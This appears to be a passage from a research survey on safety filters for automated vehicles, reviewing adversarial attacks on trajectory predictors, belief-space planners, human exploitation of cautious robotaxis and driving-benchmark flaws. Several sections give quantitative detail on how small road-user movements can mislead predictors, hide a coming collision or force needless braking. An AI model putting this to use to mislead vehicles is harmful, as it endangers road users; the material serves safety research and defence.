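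Deception was harder to sustain. On one dataset, 54% of attacks on a single forecast caused an error of more than half a lane, compared with 22% when the attacker had to mislead every forecast for three seconds. Attackers did about as well without access to the model's internals as with it. Movements designed for one model usually increased the errors of another too, so keeping the software secret gives only limited protection.

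In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) objected that many of these movements were unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues had taken their acceleration limits from recorded data, in which noisy measurements imply accelerations above 20 m/s². A top sports car reaches about 10 m/s². When Cao and colleagues applied realistic limits, the earlier method had almost no effect. For one model, the average error was 1.83 metres without an attack, 2.34 metres with the original method and 1.88 metres with the corrected one.

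Their own method, which uses a model of how a vehicle steers and accelerates, raised the error to 3.39 metres while staying within those limits. They then connected the predictor to two kinds of planner and ran 150 scenes. When the car replanned every half second, it hit another vehicle in 12 scenes with a rule-based planner and 7 with one that optimised its path. When it followed a six-second plan without replanning, the counts rose to 26 and 10. The other vehicles replayed recorded movements and couldn't get out of the way, so these counts may overstate the danger.

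Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) found a further problem with the earlier tests. If a driver's approach to a junction makes a left turn look unlikely but also makes it impossible, the forecast is right and the driver has deceived nobody. They therefore required the vehicle's later movements to stay drivable and close to the original manoeuvre as well.

One study tested Trajectron++, a widely used prediction model, on 1,024 left turns that 16 people had made in a driving simulator. Its forecasts of the next 1.2 seconds were off by an average of 0.115 metres on the original turns. An attack that shifted the vehicle's positions freely raised the error to about 4 metres, but required average accelerations of more than 30 m/s², which no ordinary car can produce. When the attack was limited to movements a car could make, the error reached 1.03 metres. When the vehicle also had to complete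 its turn, the same attack raised the error to only 0.25 metres, although another version, aimed at the last predicted position, raised it to 0.58 metres.

The newest of these studies, *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), reports larger effects. It assumes an attacker who learns only whether each attempt succeeded. Shifts of less than 0.45 metres made one manoeuvre look like another (for example, driving straight on looked like turning) in 41% to 81% of attempts. Attacks designed to increase the forecast error instead multiplied it by 1.9 to 4.2.

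Li and colleagues set no explicit limits on acceleration or steering. They try to keep the movement realistic by keeping the altered path close to the original, but closeness alone doesn't ensure this. If a vehicle's position shifts by 0.45 metres one way and then the other at successive readings, the extra acceleration can reach 7 m/s² with two readings a second and 180 m/s² with ten. Their results show that the predictors are fragile, but not how often a driver could exploit this.

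Defences help only partly. Zhang and colleagues retrained models on disturbed and smoothed data, which reduced the error under attack by 26% but raised the error in normal traffic by 11%. Their detector for unsteady acceleration caught 88% of the misleading movements but also flagged 27% of ordinary ones. If one driver in a thousand were deceptive, only about one in 300 of the drivers it flagged would be deceptive.

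### Needless braking and hidden collisions

An attacker can make a car brake for a danger that doesn't exist, or hide a real danger until it is too late. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a vehicle drives straight in the next lane, but the predictor forecasts that it will cut in. The car's planner then commands braking of 12 m/s². That exceeds the 10 m/s² in the German rule on automated lane keeping, so a car following close behind might not stop in time. With the retrained predictor, the planner commands 6 m/s².

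Schumann and colleagues looked for movements that would end in a collision while the forecast still showed a safe turn. About 72% of the resulting paths led to a collision, assuming the oncoming automated car kept going straight at constant speed. The largest gap between the altered past movements and the originals averaged only 5 to 7 centimetres, and the forecasts stayed as close to the original turn as they were before the change.

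The driver's movements therefore looked almost exactly like the start of an ordinary turn. The predictor forecast one, and the driver then did something else. Better inference could do little to correct the forecast, because the movements contained hardly any evidence of the driver's intention. A filter could help by allowing for departures from the forecast. If a driver changes their acceleration by 2 m/s², the most that Schumann and colleagues allowed, the vehicle is about 1.4 metres from its expected position after 1.2 seconds. A change in steering increases that distance.

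Defending against the two kinds of attack requires opposite changes to the filter's probability threshold. If the threshold is low, a driver can make the car slow down by making a cut-in look only slightly more likely. Raising the threshold makes that harder, but makes it easier for a driver who intends to cut in to keep the estimated probability below it.

A safety filter should give more weight to hidden collisions than to needless braking, because the car may have no time left to respond once it discovers its mistake. But needless braking can also injure people, and more road users are likely to try to cause it, since a driver can gain space that way without risking a crash themselves.

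### What would settle the question

None of these studies isolates how much hiding adds to the danger. A driver who swerves 1.2 seconds before meeting the car may cause a crash even if the car's software classified the driver as hostile from the start. Researchers could measure the effect of hiding by running the same encounters twice, once with the opponent's type hidden from the car and once with it provided at the start. The difference in failures would be the gain from hiding, much like Rostobaya and colleagues' value of information.

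The test would need to include the complete system with its filter, since a wrong forecast does no harm if the filter catches the resulting action. The opponent would have to move in ways a real person or vehicle could, and other traffic would have to react. The opponent would also need new training against each filter, because tactics that work against one may fail against another.

*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) describes a test platform with some of these features. It first records how the driving system under test handles a scene. A hostile vehicle then picks a path from a set of realistic forecasts, based on how plausible and smooth each path is and how likely it is to cause a collision with the recorded car. When the scene is run again, the hostile vehicle follows that path and can't respond if the car behaves differently.

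If telling the car the opponent's type prevented many failures, designers would have good reason to include the car's belief about that type in the safety calculation, as Hu and colleagues do. If it prevented few, widening the control bound would be better than modelling deception. Their simulations with a pedestrian trained to deceive provide part of this comparison, but its importance in traffic also depends on how often real people try to mislead cars.

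## Whether people exploit or deceive automated vehicles

A road user can gain something by misleading an automated car, but that doesn't show that anyone does it. There is good evidence that people take advantage of a cautious car, though evidence that they disguise their intentions from one is much harder to find.

### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Millard-Ball, in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, applies the game to a pedestrian and a car at a crossing. Both want to go first and to avoid a collision. The pedestrian has far more to lose in a collision, and the driver might be drunk or distracted, so pedestrians today usually yield even when they have the right of way.

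With an automated car, a pedestrian can step out knowing that it will stop, as long as it has room to brake. Millard-Ball expects cyclists and other drivers to take advantage of this too, and thinks automated cars could become so slow in dense city centres that people would walk or cycle instead.

Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, chose their own numbers for a similar game, in which a cyclist meets a car at a crossing. These are some of the cyclist's payoffs:

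| Cyclist's choice | Car stops | Car keeps going |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ride across | 20 | -500 |
| Wait for an automated car | 3 | 5 |
| Wait for a human driver | 6 | 8 |

In this game, the automated car always does better by stopping. The cyclist therefore rides, because riding has a payoff of 20 and waiting has a payoff of 3. A human driver might not stop, so riding is the better choice only if the chance of the driver not stopping is below 14/522, or 2.7%.

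By the same calculation, the cyclist should ride in the automated car's case only if the chance that it fails to stop is below 3.3%. If the harm from being hit were 500,000 instead of 500, the limit would be about one in 30,000. The argument that people will take every gap therefore holds only if they are almost certain that the car has seen them and will brake.

In a simulator, drivers took most of the openings a yielding car gave them, but not all. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed an experiment in which 50 people in virtual-reality headsets drove up to an intersection at about the same time as an automated car. The car always gave way, never gave way, or imitated human drivers. Their trial counts give these rates:

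| Car's behaviour | Driver went first, all trials | Driver went first when the car had right of way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always gives way | 76% of 199 | 72% of 75 |
| Imitates human drivers | 58% of 200 | 45% of 75 |
| Never gives way | 5% of 195 | 4% of 71 |

A driver who goes ahead because the other car has stopped may just be accepting an offer to go first, so the first row doesn't prove exploitation. It does show that the car that always yielded lost its right of way far more often than the one that drove like a person.

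### Shorter gaps in front of Waymo's cars

Alhuraish and colleagues looked for the same effect in real traffic. They searched 25,906 recordings from Waymo's cars, each about nine seconds long, for vehicles that changed lanes into the space in front of the Waymo or in front of a human driver nearby. They measured the gap between the two vehicles at the moment the first one crossed into the lane:

| | In front of Waymo's car | In front of human drivers |
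| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps from 5 m to under 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gaps of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

Speed could explain some of the difference, so they repeated the comparison using only cases in which the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. This left 291 cut-ins in front of Waymo's car and 1,007 in front of human drivers. The median gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres, so most of the difference remained. (The paper also reports how fast drivers closed in on each kind of car, but those figures contradict one another.)

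The effect is real but modest. If you picked one cut-in of each kind at random, the one in front of the Waymo would have the smaller gap about 57% of the time.

Deliberate exploitation and trust in the car's braking could both explain the shorter gaps, but neither obviously explains why the very shortest gaps were rarer in front of the Waymo. A driver who was sure the car would give way could cut in at 4 metres as easily as at 8. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the car's braking prevents some of the shortest gaps.

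The result could also arise because Waymo's cars all drive in much the same way, while the human group mixes drivers who follow closely with drivers who hang back. The spaces in front of Waymo's cars should therefore vary less, which by itself would produce fewer very short gaps and fewer very long ones. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the car's own following distance may affect the result, and that they could not observe what drivers intended. Waymo's researchers described the dataset in 2021, so it can't show what drivers have learned since.

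A field test in the Netherlands avoided part of this problem by making the same test car look either automated or human-driven. Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, had 18 people drive near it on a closed course. A person secretly drove the "automated" car, a method known as Wizard of Oz. When participants could recognise the car as automated, they accepted smaller gaps and merged closer in front of it after overtaking.

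Alhuraish and colleagues cite this test as confirmation that drivers exploit automated cars. Soni and colleagues say more cautiously that drivers might exploit them. Another simulator study, *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, found significant behavioral changes in more than 90% of participants, but the changes differed between participants, so the size of the effect was unclear.

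### People learn what a car will do

If people need to know how a car behaves to exploit it, they should exploit it more as they gain experience with it. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* with a simulated car that tried to slow people down, for example by merging in front of them. Its controller assumed that people would respond to a given manoeuvre the same way every time.

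Forty-five people took part online and ten used a steering wheel and pedals. Each met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. They earned points for progress and lost them for crashing. The online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or try to pass.

At first the car often succeeded. By the end, the online participants passed it significantly more often, and the ten drivers got significantly further along the road. The only exception was the online roundabout, where people had rarely yielded even at the start. The drivers had practised without the automated car until they reached expert scores, so learning the controls probably doesn't fully explain their improvement.

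This is good evidence that people adapt to a car's behavior within a dozen encounters. It is weaker evidence about how much they would risk on a real road, because participants who crashed in the experiment lost only points.

### Cars that are harder to predict

A car could respond by becoming less predictable. Sagheb and colleagues tried this first with a drone whose path crossed that of a person carrying blocks across a room. One version always backed off when the person came within a fixed distance. The other varied the distance at random, so people couldn't tell how close they had to get to make it back off. Eleven people met each version 25 times, and the unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing away.

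They then had 20 people drive a simulated car alongside three automated ones, 60 times each. One automated car used the fixed model of human behaviour, and another added random noise to it. The third was designed to learn how people were adapting, and it was the only one that could still slow people down after 30 encounters. It also crashed less than the others at the intersection, though no less than the noisy one on the highway. Participants found it harder to predict than the others.

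Here the car is the one hiding its intentions, and people don't like it. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, measured the cost with 30 people in a simulator. In each encounter, the automated car tried to merge in front of the participant, who could slow down to let it in or speed up to block it. Each person went through 20 merges with each of three controllers:

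| Controller | Median trust (1 to 7) | Median comfort (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to read and accommodating | 5 | 5 |
| Switches between the two | 3 | 4 |
| Hard to read and assertive | 2 | 2 |

The switching controller became hard to read when fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded or when it estimated that the person expected it to yield. Otherwise, it was easy to read.

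Participants got furthest along the road with the accommodating car, and they got further with it as the merges went on, which Mun and colleagues interpret as exploitation. The switching car held people back about as well as the assertive one and kept more of their trust, but it scored significantly worse on comfort than the accommodating car.

Mun and colleagues also conclude that people take advantage of a car because it is predictable, not because it is polite. In simulation, an assertive but predictable car did no better than the accommodating one. But they had programmed their simulated drivers to become aggressive whenever the car was predictable for long enough, so this result largely follows from that rule. They did not test such a car on people. In Broaddus and colleagues' data, drivers almost never got ahead of a car that never gave way, even though that car was completely predictable.

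Another approach is to let the car sometimes refuse to yield. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested this with a real vehicle and 27 pedestrians, who each made 20 crossings. When the vehicle and a pedestrian were on course to meet, the vehicle chose at random between full speed and half speed, and became more likely to slow down as they got closer. It drove at no more than 0.2 m/s, and the pedestrians had to take small steps from tile to tile so that they also moved slowly.

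Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts, but this is little evidence of who had the advantage, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss to keep the contests even. A penalty of about three seconds of lost time for a conflict at the crossing point best explained when people gave way. That penalty is far too low for a real collision. Soni and Fox suggest that people were avoiding the discomfort of a near miss and trusted the safety operator on board to stop the vehicle.

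The operator made three emergency stops. All the people involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive if there had been no operator.

None of these methods removes the basic weakness Millard-Ball described. Mun and colleagues' planner heavily penalises any plan whose estimated cost, including the risk of a collision, exceeds a limit. A safety filter would likewise override an assertive move that risked a crash. The car can bluff only up to that point, so a road user who is willing to take more risk will make it yield.

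### Blocking robotaxis

In 2024, KQED reported that two men had stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and asked the woman inside for her phone number. She asked them to move, but the car remained stopped for a few minutes. According to Futurism, Waymo described such incidents as "exceedingly rare" among the 100,000 trips it was then providing each week.

Attacks in 2026 lasted longer. SFist's *What happens when the Waymo you're riding in gets attacked* (2026) describes a man who punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes in January while shouting at the three people inside for "giving money to a robot". The car's software keeps it from moving when a person is too close. The New York Times' *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) quotes one of the passengers as saying that riders deserve more safety than that. He stopped using Waymo for a time.

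In May, two people attacked another Waymo in San Francisco and shattered its windscreen while a passenger sat in the front seat. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that for about ten minutes the passenger could not sound the horn or get customer service to move the car.

A filter that worked exactly as intended could still leave a passenger in this position, because a stationary car surrounded by people isn't colliding with anyone. Attackers can do this just by standing next to the car, without misleading it.

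### Where is the deception?

The case closest to deception is from September 2026. Carscoops' *PSA* describes a video of a man who hid behind a pole and then jumped into the road in front of a Tesla Cybercab, apparently to see whether it would stop, which it did. He tried again at least twice, and on the last attempt he didn't step into the road.

When he hid behind the pole, the car had not detected him, so he could not deceive it about his intentions. The remedy for this is to drive carefully where visibility is limited, as RSS requires. His last attempt may have been a feint, or he may have changed his mind.

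None of these experiments or news reports describes a person who moved to mislead a car about where they were going or what they could do. Drivers who cut in front of a Waymo want its space, and people who block one want it to stop, so it helps them if the car predicts their movements correctly. Nor does anyone in these accounts seem to have wanted the car to hit them, whereas Hu and colleagues' simulated pedestrian learned to cause a collision.

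People may deceive automated vehicles even if traffic recordings don't show it. The recordings show movements but not intentions, so a successful deception looks like a change of mind. People have also had little reason to deceive a cautious car, since they can already stop it by stepping in front of it.

A belief-space filter would give people a reason to deceive automated vehicles. Drivers in Sagheb and colleagues' study learned a new car's habits within a dozen encounters, so designers can't assume that people will behave the same way around the new filter as they did around the old one. But learning to deceive the car would be dangerous. A Segway rider who experiments with the car's belief risks being hit, whereas anyone can safely discover that a cautious car stops for pedestrians. Soni and Fox's three testers were bold because somebody else was ready to stop the vehicle.

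### Rare cases still count

Designers who plan for a hostile opponent can accept all of this and still argue that a safety filter has to cover rare events. Broaddus and colleagues cite 400,000 Waymo trips a week. If someone tried to deceive the car on one trip in a million, a single company would face about 21 such encounters a year. Most might end harmlessly, but engineers can't dismiss them as they could for a single test car.

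But this argument would equally justify guarding against every possible swerve on a busy highway, which no car can do. To decide which cases to cover, designers need to know not only how rare each one is, but also how much harm it does and how much the protection delays all the other trips.

A better argument for a filter that can handle such movements is that they can also occur without deceit. The Segway rider who stands still and then sets off may be deceiving the car, but may also have been waiting for a gap in traffic or looking at a phone. Ordinary riders would therefore violate the inference hypothesis too, probably much more often than hostile ones.

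### Data that could settle it

Companies that run robotaxis could start by counting how often, and in what circumstances, a road user does something outside the inferred control bound. They could do this by running the filter's calculation on existing recordings, without letting it control a car. The count would measure how often the inference hypothesis fails in ordinary traffic, which matters more to a designer than road users' motives. It would not distinguish deception from changes of mind or show how people would adapt once the filter was in use.

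To identify deception, researchers need to know what people intended. They could give participants secret destinations and have them cross in front of the same car, made to look automated in some trials but not in others, as in the Dutch test. *Field test dataset on human driven vehicles' behaviour in mixed traffic* (Reddy, Farah and van Arem, 2025) provides the data from that test, which could serve as a model. If people revealed their destinations later when the car looked automated, that would suggest concealment.

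The most direct test would have people repeatedly cross in front of a car with a belief-space filter in virtual reality, and pay them for crossing quickly without telling them how the filter works. A control group would face a car whose filter uses a fixed bound. If people in both groups only learned to step out sooner, they would be exploiting the car's caution. If those facing the belief-space filter also learned to stand still before dashing across, or to move first towards a place they did not intend to go, they would have learned to deceive the car without being told how.

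## What simulated road-crossing tests show about safety and permissiveness

So far, belief-space filters have been tested on simulated people. Hu and colleagues ran the crossing scene thousands of times with four of the planners introduced earlier: the most-probable-type planner, the contingency planner that permanently drops unlikely types, the fixed-bound planner, and the belief-space planner, which guards against the inferred control bound.

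Each planner drove the car for the whole trip, so there was no separate task policy for a filter to correct. The tests therefore measure permissiveness by how often and how quickly the car finished the trip, not by how often a filter intervened.

### A scene small enough to solve exactly

Hu and colleagues first simplified the scene to five coordinates so that they could compute the planners on a grid. Three coordinates described the car, down from five, one described the person, who could move only along a straight line, and one described the car's belief. They used the same grid resolution for all four planners, then tested each planner in 1,000 random encounters that varied in the starting positions, the car's initial belief and the person's hidden type.

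| Planner | Failures when the inference hypothesis holds | Average time | Failures when it is broken | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most probable type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Contingency | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Fixed-bound | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Belief-space | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

While the hypothesis held, the belief-space planner was as safe as the fixed-bound planner and finished 1.5 seconds sooner. It was only a quarter of a second slower than the most-probable-type planner, which failed in one trial in nine. The theory predicts no failures here, so this result mainly confirms that the grid was fine enough. (With no failures in 1,000 trials, the true rate is probably below 0.3%.)

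Hu and colleagues mildly violated the hypothesis by letting the person take actions from any type with a probability of at least 0.05, while the planner still ignored types below 0.2. In the earlier numerical example, a Segway rider who had stood still for one observation could now dash across, because the type that dashes had a probability of 0.12. After two observations of standing still, that probability fell to 0.02, so the rider still could not dash.

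Even so, the belief-space planner failed in 33 of the 1,000 trials. The contingency planner failed in 37, but the difference is too small to rank the two. The fixed-bound planner still had no failures, because its list already included every move the person made.

### The full crossing scene

In the full version, the car follows a bicycle model, in which it can change direction only by steering while it moves. The person is a point whose velocity can change instantly. Each of the nine destinations has its own range of velocities, centred on the velocity that leads towards it. This version has 18 dimensions, including those for the car's belief, so Hu and colleagues trained neural networks instead of using a grid.

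Each planner again faced 1,000 random encounters with each kind of simulated person. A trial counted as a failure if the car hit the person or left the road, and as a time-out if the car took more than 10 seconds. There were four kinds of simulated person:

- **Confined deceiver:** a network trained to make the belief-space car fail, which the simulator keeps inside the inferred control bound.
- **Unconfined deceiver:** the same network without that restriction.
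- **Plain adversary:** a network trained to make a fixed-bound car fail, with no access to the car's belief.
- **Goal-seeker:** a person who heads for a random destination, with some noise in their movements.

Each cell gives the percentage of trials that failed, then the percentage that timed out:

| Simulated person | Most probable type | Contingency | Fixed-bound | Belief-space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
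| Confined deceiver | 40.7 / 0 | 31.2 / 8.3 | 22.3 / 62.3 | 5.7 / 0.2 |
| Unconfined deceiver | 62.5 / 0 | 51.3 / 2.3 | 8.1 / 76.3 | 36.4 / 0 |
| Plain adversary | 5.2 / 0 | 1.5 / 0.8 | 7.4 / 73.8 | 1.0 / 0.5 |
| Goal-seeker | 10.3 / 0 | 6.0 / 8.5 | 5.2 / 49.3 | 0.5 / 0.2 |

Hu's 2026 figures for the confined deceiver are the 2023 results with completion counted differently, not a replication. Hu reports that the belief-space filter was safe in 94.3% of trials and completed the task in 99.8%, while the fixed-bound filter was safe in 77.7% and completed the task in 37.6%. The safety rates are 100% minus the failure rates in the first row. The completion rates match the 2023 results to within one trial in 1,000 if every trial that did not time out counts as completed, including those in which the car crashed. The car reached the end of the road without a failure in only 15.4% of trials with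 the fixed-bound filter, and in 94.1% with the belief-space filter.

### When the deceiver leaves the bound

When the deceiver had to stay within the inferred bound, the belief-space planner failed 5.7% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the fixed-bound planner. When the same deceiver could leave that bound, the belief-space planner's failure rate rose to 36.4%, while the fixed-bound planner's fell to 8.1%. The belief-space planner's safety advantage therefore depends on the person staying within the inferred bound.

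The fixed-bound planner had a lower failure rate but often got stuck. With the unconfined deceiver, it timed out in three-quarters of trials and reached the end safely in 15.6%, compared with 63.6% for the belief-space planner. A designer could reasonably prefer the fixed-bound planner anyway, since a time-out delays the passengers and a collision may kill someone.

Which planner fails less often overall depends on which road users the car meets. If all of them were either goal-seekers or unconfined deceivers, the belief-space planner would fail less often as long as deceivers made up less than about 14% of them. Real streets surely have far fewer deceivers than that. But this calculation depends on the fixed-bound planner failing with 5.2% of goal-seekers, and a better-trained one might fail less often. A fixed-bound planner as reliable as the exact one in the smaller scene would fail less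 often than the belief-space planner whatever the share of deceivers.

Even the lowest failure rate in the table, the belief-space planner's 0.5% with goal-seekers, is far too high for a real car. That is one failure in every 200 encounters with people who aren't trying to cause trouble.

The table also shows roughly how much deception adds to the danger. The most-probable-type planner failed in 5.2% of trials with the plain adversary and 40.7% with the confined deceiver. The contingency planner failed in 1.5% and 31.2%, and the belief-space planner in 1.0% and 5.7%.

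These differences do not isolate the effect of hiding a type, because the two opponents also trained against different cars. The plain adversary did less damage to the most-probable-type and contingency planners than ordinary goal-seekers did. It had learned to obstruct a car that guards against everything, and those tactics apparently worked badly against less cautious cars.

Both deceivers also have abilities that no real person has, which in these respects makes the tests harsher than a real street. They receive the car's exact belief at every step. The confined one may also use the moves of any type still plausible under the car's belief, not just its own hidden type, so it can sometimes follow a move only a pedestrian could make with one only a Segway rider could make.

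### Why the fixed-bound planner fails at all

A fixed bound that covers every move the person can make should prevent every failure, and it did in the smaller scene. Hu and colleagues do not explain the failures in the full scene, but their method suggests several possible causes.

The simplest explanation for these failures is approximation error. When the trained network overestimates how safe a situation is, the car enters it and may have no safe way out. Errors are especially likely with an opponent whose behaviour did not appear in the car's training. The fixed-bound planner failed in 7.4% of trials against the plain adversary, which came from the same kind of training, but in 22.3% against the confined deceiver.

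Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the unconfined deceiver was just as unfamiliar and caused only 8.1%. An opponent that always chose the worst move for the car would do at least as much damage unconfined as confined. The deceiver had learned to defeat the belief-space car, so neither version shows how badly the fixed-bound planner could do.

Some trials may also have failed because they began outside the safe set, where the guarantee does not apply. A fixed bound makes that set smaller. In later verification runs, Hu tested the belief-space filter from 20,000 starting situations inside its learned safe set, and only 2.2% of them led to a failure.

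The equation may have contributed, because it counts never arriving as a failure. Suppose the arrival margin is the distance to the destination, and both margins are in metres. A car that stops safely 20 metres short scores -20, while one that overlaps the person's safety zone by a metre scores -1. If the planner cannot guarantee a safe arrival, the equation can therefore score a crash higher than a safe stop. This would affect the fixed-bound planner most, since it most often finds no guaranteed way past. Whether this happened depends on the scale of the two margins.

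The learned fixed-bound planner's time-outs should also be read with caution. In the smaller scene, the exact version took only 1.5 seconds longer on average than the belief-space planner, but in the full scene the learned version timed out in 49% to 76% of trials. Part of this difference is real, because the person in the full scene can also move along the road to stay in the car's way. The rest may come from training. The full-scene tests compare two ways of choosing a control bound, each implemented in imperfect software, so the results cannot separate the effect of the bound from the effect of the software's flaws.

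### Two individual encounters

In the run described earlier, the person alternated between walking and Segway-like movements until the car's swerve revealed that they were a pedestrian. The run ended well because the car still had room to turn. The same tactic could have been much more dangerous if the person had kept the car uncertain until it was too close to turn away.

In another trial, the car started with a probability of 0.92 that the person would not cross the road, and the person could break the inference hypothesis. Hu and colleagues ran it with all four planners from the same starting point:

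| Planner | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Most probable type | Took no precautions until the last moment and hit the person at 6.2 seconds |
| Contingency | Had permanently dropped every destination across the road and hit the person at 6.7 seconds |
| Fixed-bound | Stopped and ran out of time at 10 seconds |
| Belief-space | Slowed down, avoided the person and reached the end of the road |

At first, the belief-space planner also left out every destination across the road, but it restored one as the person began to cross. The contingency planner could not restore any.

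### An intersection with a neural predictor

The crossing scene uses Bayes' rule and a short list of types. Modern automated cars are more likely to predict other vehicles' paths with a large neural network, so Hu and colleagues tested their method with one, the Motion Transformer. They used an intersection from Waymo's recordings that the automated car has to cross while an oncoming car may turn left in front of it.

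The predictor takes 1.1 seconds of past movement and returns 64 possible paths for the next 8 seconds, each with a probability. For each path, the filter calculates the acceleration and steering the other driver would need to follow it. Each path therefore has three numbers (acceleration, steering and probability), so the 64 paths give 192 belief dimensions. Eight physical coordinates bring the total to 200.

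Each predicted action then gets a margin of ±2 m/s² in acceleration and ±0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in steering. The simulated driver can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s² and steer up to 0.5 radians either way. With a single predicted path, the filter therefore guards against at most 8% of the driver's possible actions.

The inferred bound combines these small regions after the software merges overlapping paths and drops paths with a probability below 0.05. This threshold could leave the filter with no actions to guard against when the car is most uncertain. If the predictor split its probability evenly among more than 20 distinct paths, the software would drop all of them.

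In the main test, the oncoming driver turned left and later slowed down to block the automated car. After 0.3 seconds, the belief-space car had predicted the turn. It kept its speed down and got past safely. The fixed-bound car also got past, but swerved more sharply. A planner that relied on the predictor and replanned at every step crashed.

Hu and colleagues also tried two other starting arrangements, one with an oncoming driver turning left and one with a driver merging. The belief-space car stayed safe in both. The fixed-bound car left the road while dodging the other driver, and the replanning car crashed. A close look at the opponent's driving showed that small changes in its movement could greatly change the forecast. The opponent had learned to use this to cut off the automated car, without being told how the predictor worked.

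The simulated tests also included scenes with a third vehicle, where the automated car treated whichever vehicle was nearest as the opponent. The car got through the examples shown, but this approach does not guarantee safety when avoiding the nearest vehicle means turning towards another.

This case shows that the training procedure can work when it includes a large predictor. It gives little evidence of how often the resulting filter is safe, because Hu and colleagues report only a few runs at one intersection and no failure rates. They drew the failure set and the target area by hand for that intersection, assumed that the car could measure every vehicle's position exactly, and found that training became unstable unless they first taught the car to drive with no risk of collision.

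### What other driving benchmarks test

One research group designed the crossing scene and used it to test its own method. A widely used benchmark with a deceptive opponent would allow a fairer comparison, but the main benchmarks don't test how methods handle deception.

Waymax is a simulator rather than a fixed set of tests. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the tools fast enough for the billions of steps that trial-and-error training can require. Researchers could therefore plausibly use Waymax to train a simulated deceptive road user, but it doesn't come with one.

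They also describe how nuPlan, a planning benchmark based on recorded traffic, gives a planner a score of zero for a scene if the car crashes, leaves the road or makes no progress. This penalises freezing as heavily as crashing, so it rewards permissiveness, but a zero score doesn't show whether the car froze or crashed, which is the difference that matters most to a safety engineer.

Bench2Drive has become the default test for software that turns camera images directly into driving. It has 220 routes in the CARLA driving simulator, each built around one difficult situation. The best systems now score close to the maximum. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) reports a driving score of 97.71 out of 100. The same system, built on the same driving model, scores 87.4 on *Fail2Drive* (2026), which pairs each ordinary route with a version containing unfamiliar objects, layouts or behaviour. Neither benchmark tests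 how a system handles deception, because the other road users do not try to mislead the car.

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in Bench2Drive that would especially distort a test of safety filters. The benchmark's comfort score checks the ride one second at a time, and a stationary car passes every check. Across eight driving models, the score correlated at 0.97 with time spent stationary. A filter that kept the car stationary would therefore score very well on comfort.

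The benchmark's default controller can also replace the car's chosen steering with a gentler turn towards the next point on the route, and in some situations it did so in more than half of all frames. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched off this replacement on a 10-route subset, the score of the well-known model UniAD fell from 53 to 20. A car that ignored its sensors and followed the route at a constant 5 m/s had scored 49. If a safety filter commanded a sharp swerve, the default controller could cancel it, and the test would still record the result as the filter's.

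Some benchmarks hardly require the car to react to other road users. *Driving on Memory* (2026) found that a planner could score 91.1 on NAVSIM, a test based on four-second stretches of recorded driving, by relying largely on remembered road layout and the car's own recent motion. The recordings often start after the original driver has begun to brake, so the car's motion already indicates that it should slow down. The paper recommends adding road users whose behaviour differs from the recording and forces the car to respond.

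Other tests vary the surrounding traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) ran four planners among eight kinds of simulated driver and found that the results depended heavily on the kind of driver. One learned planner, SMART, collided markedly more often when the drivers around it were cautious, apparently because it had not learned how drivers who give way behave. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tests the simulated traffic instead of the car, by making the automated car depart from its recorded path and checking whether the surrounding vehicles respond sensibly. A deception test needs traffic that passes this check, because a simulated driver must be able to react to the car to time a deception.

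### Does any benchmark target the car's belief?

Adversarial scenario generators come closer to testing deception because their vehicles try to create danger. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) updates the other vehicles' paths as the scene unfolds, using the automated car's current position and motion. Its opponents are therefore more responsive than the one in *Driving in Corner Case*, which follows a path set in advance. But the method treats the car's software as a black box and scores an attack by the danger it creates. It does not search for movements that mislead the car, although an opponent might make one by chance.

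Several other tests contain part of what a deception benchmark would need:

- Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, search directly for movements that hide a coming collision from the predictor. They test the forecast at about the last moment when the automated car could still stop. But the car in their data drives at constant speed whatever the forecast says, so the test cannot show whether it would have crashed.
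- Li and colleagues make one manoeuvre look like another, and also test only the forecast.
- Mun and colleagues simulate a driver who becomes aggressive when the automated car is predictable. This driver forms a belief about the car but does not try to mislead it, so the test covers exploitation.
- Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDriveVLA*, test hostile instructions in plain language. The adversary in their test is the person giving the car orders, not another road user.

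Among the benchmarks compared here, only Hu and colleagues' tests have an opponent that chooses its movements to influence the car's belief while the car drives and responds. One reason may be that a general benchmark has to accept any driving system, and many systems have no explicit list of types whose probabilities an opponent could read.

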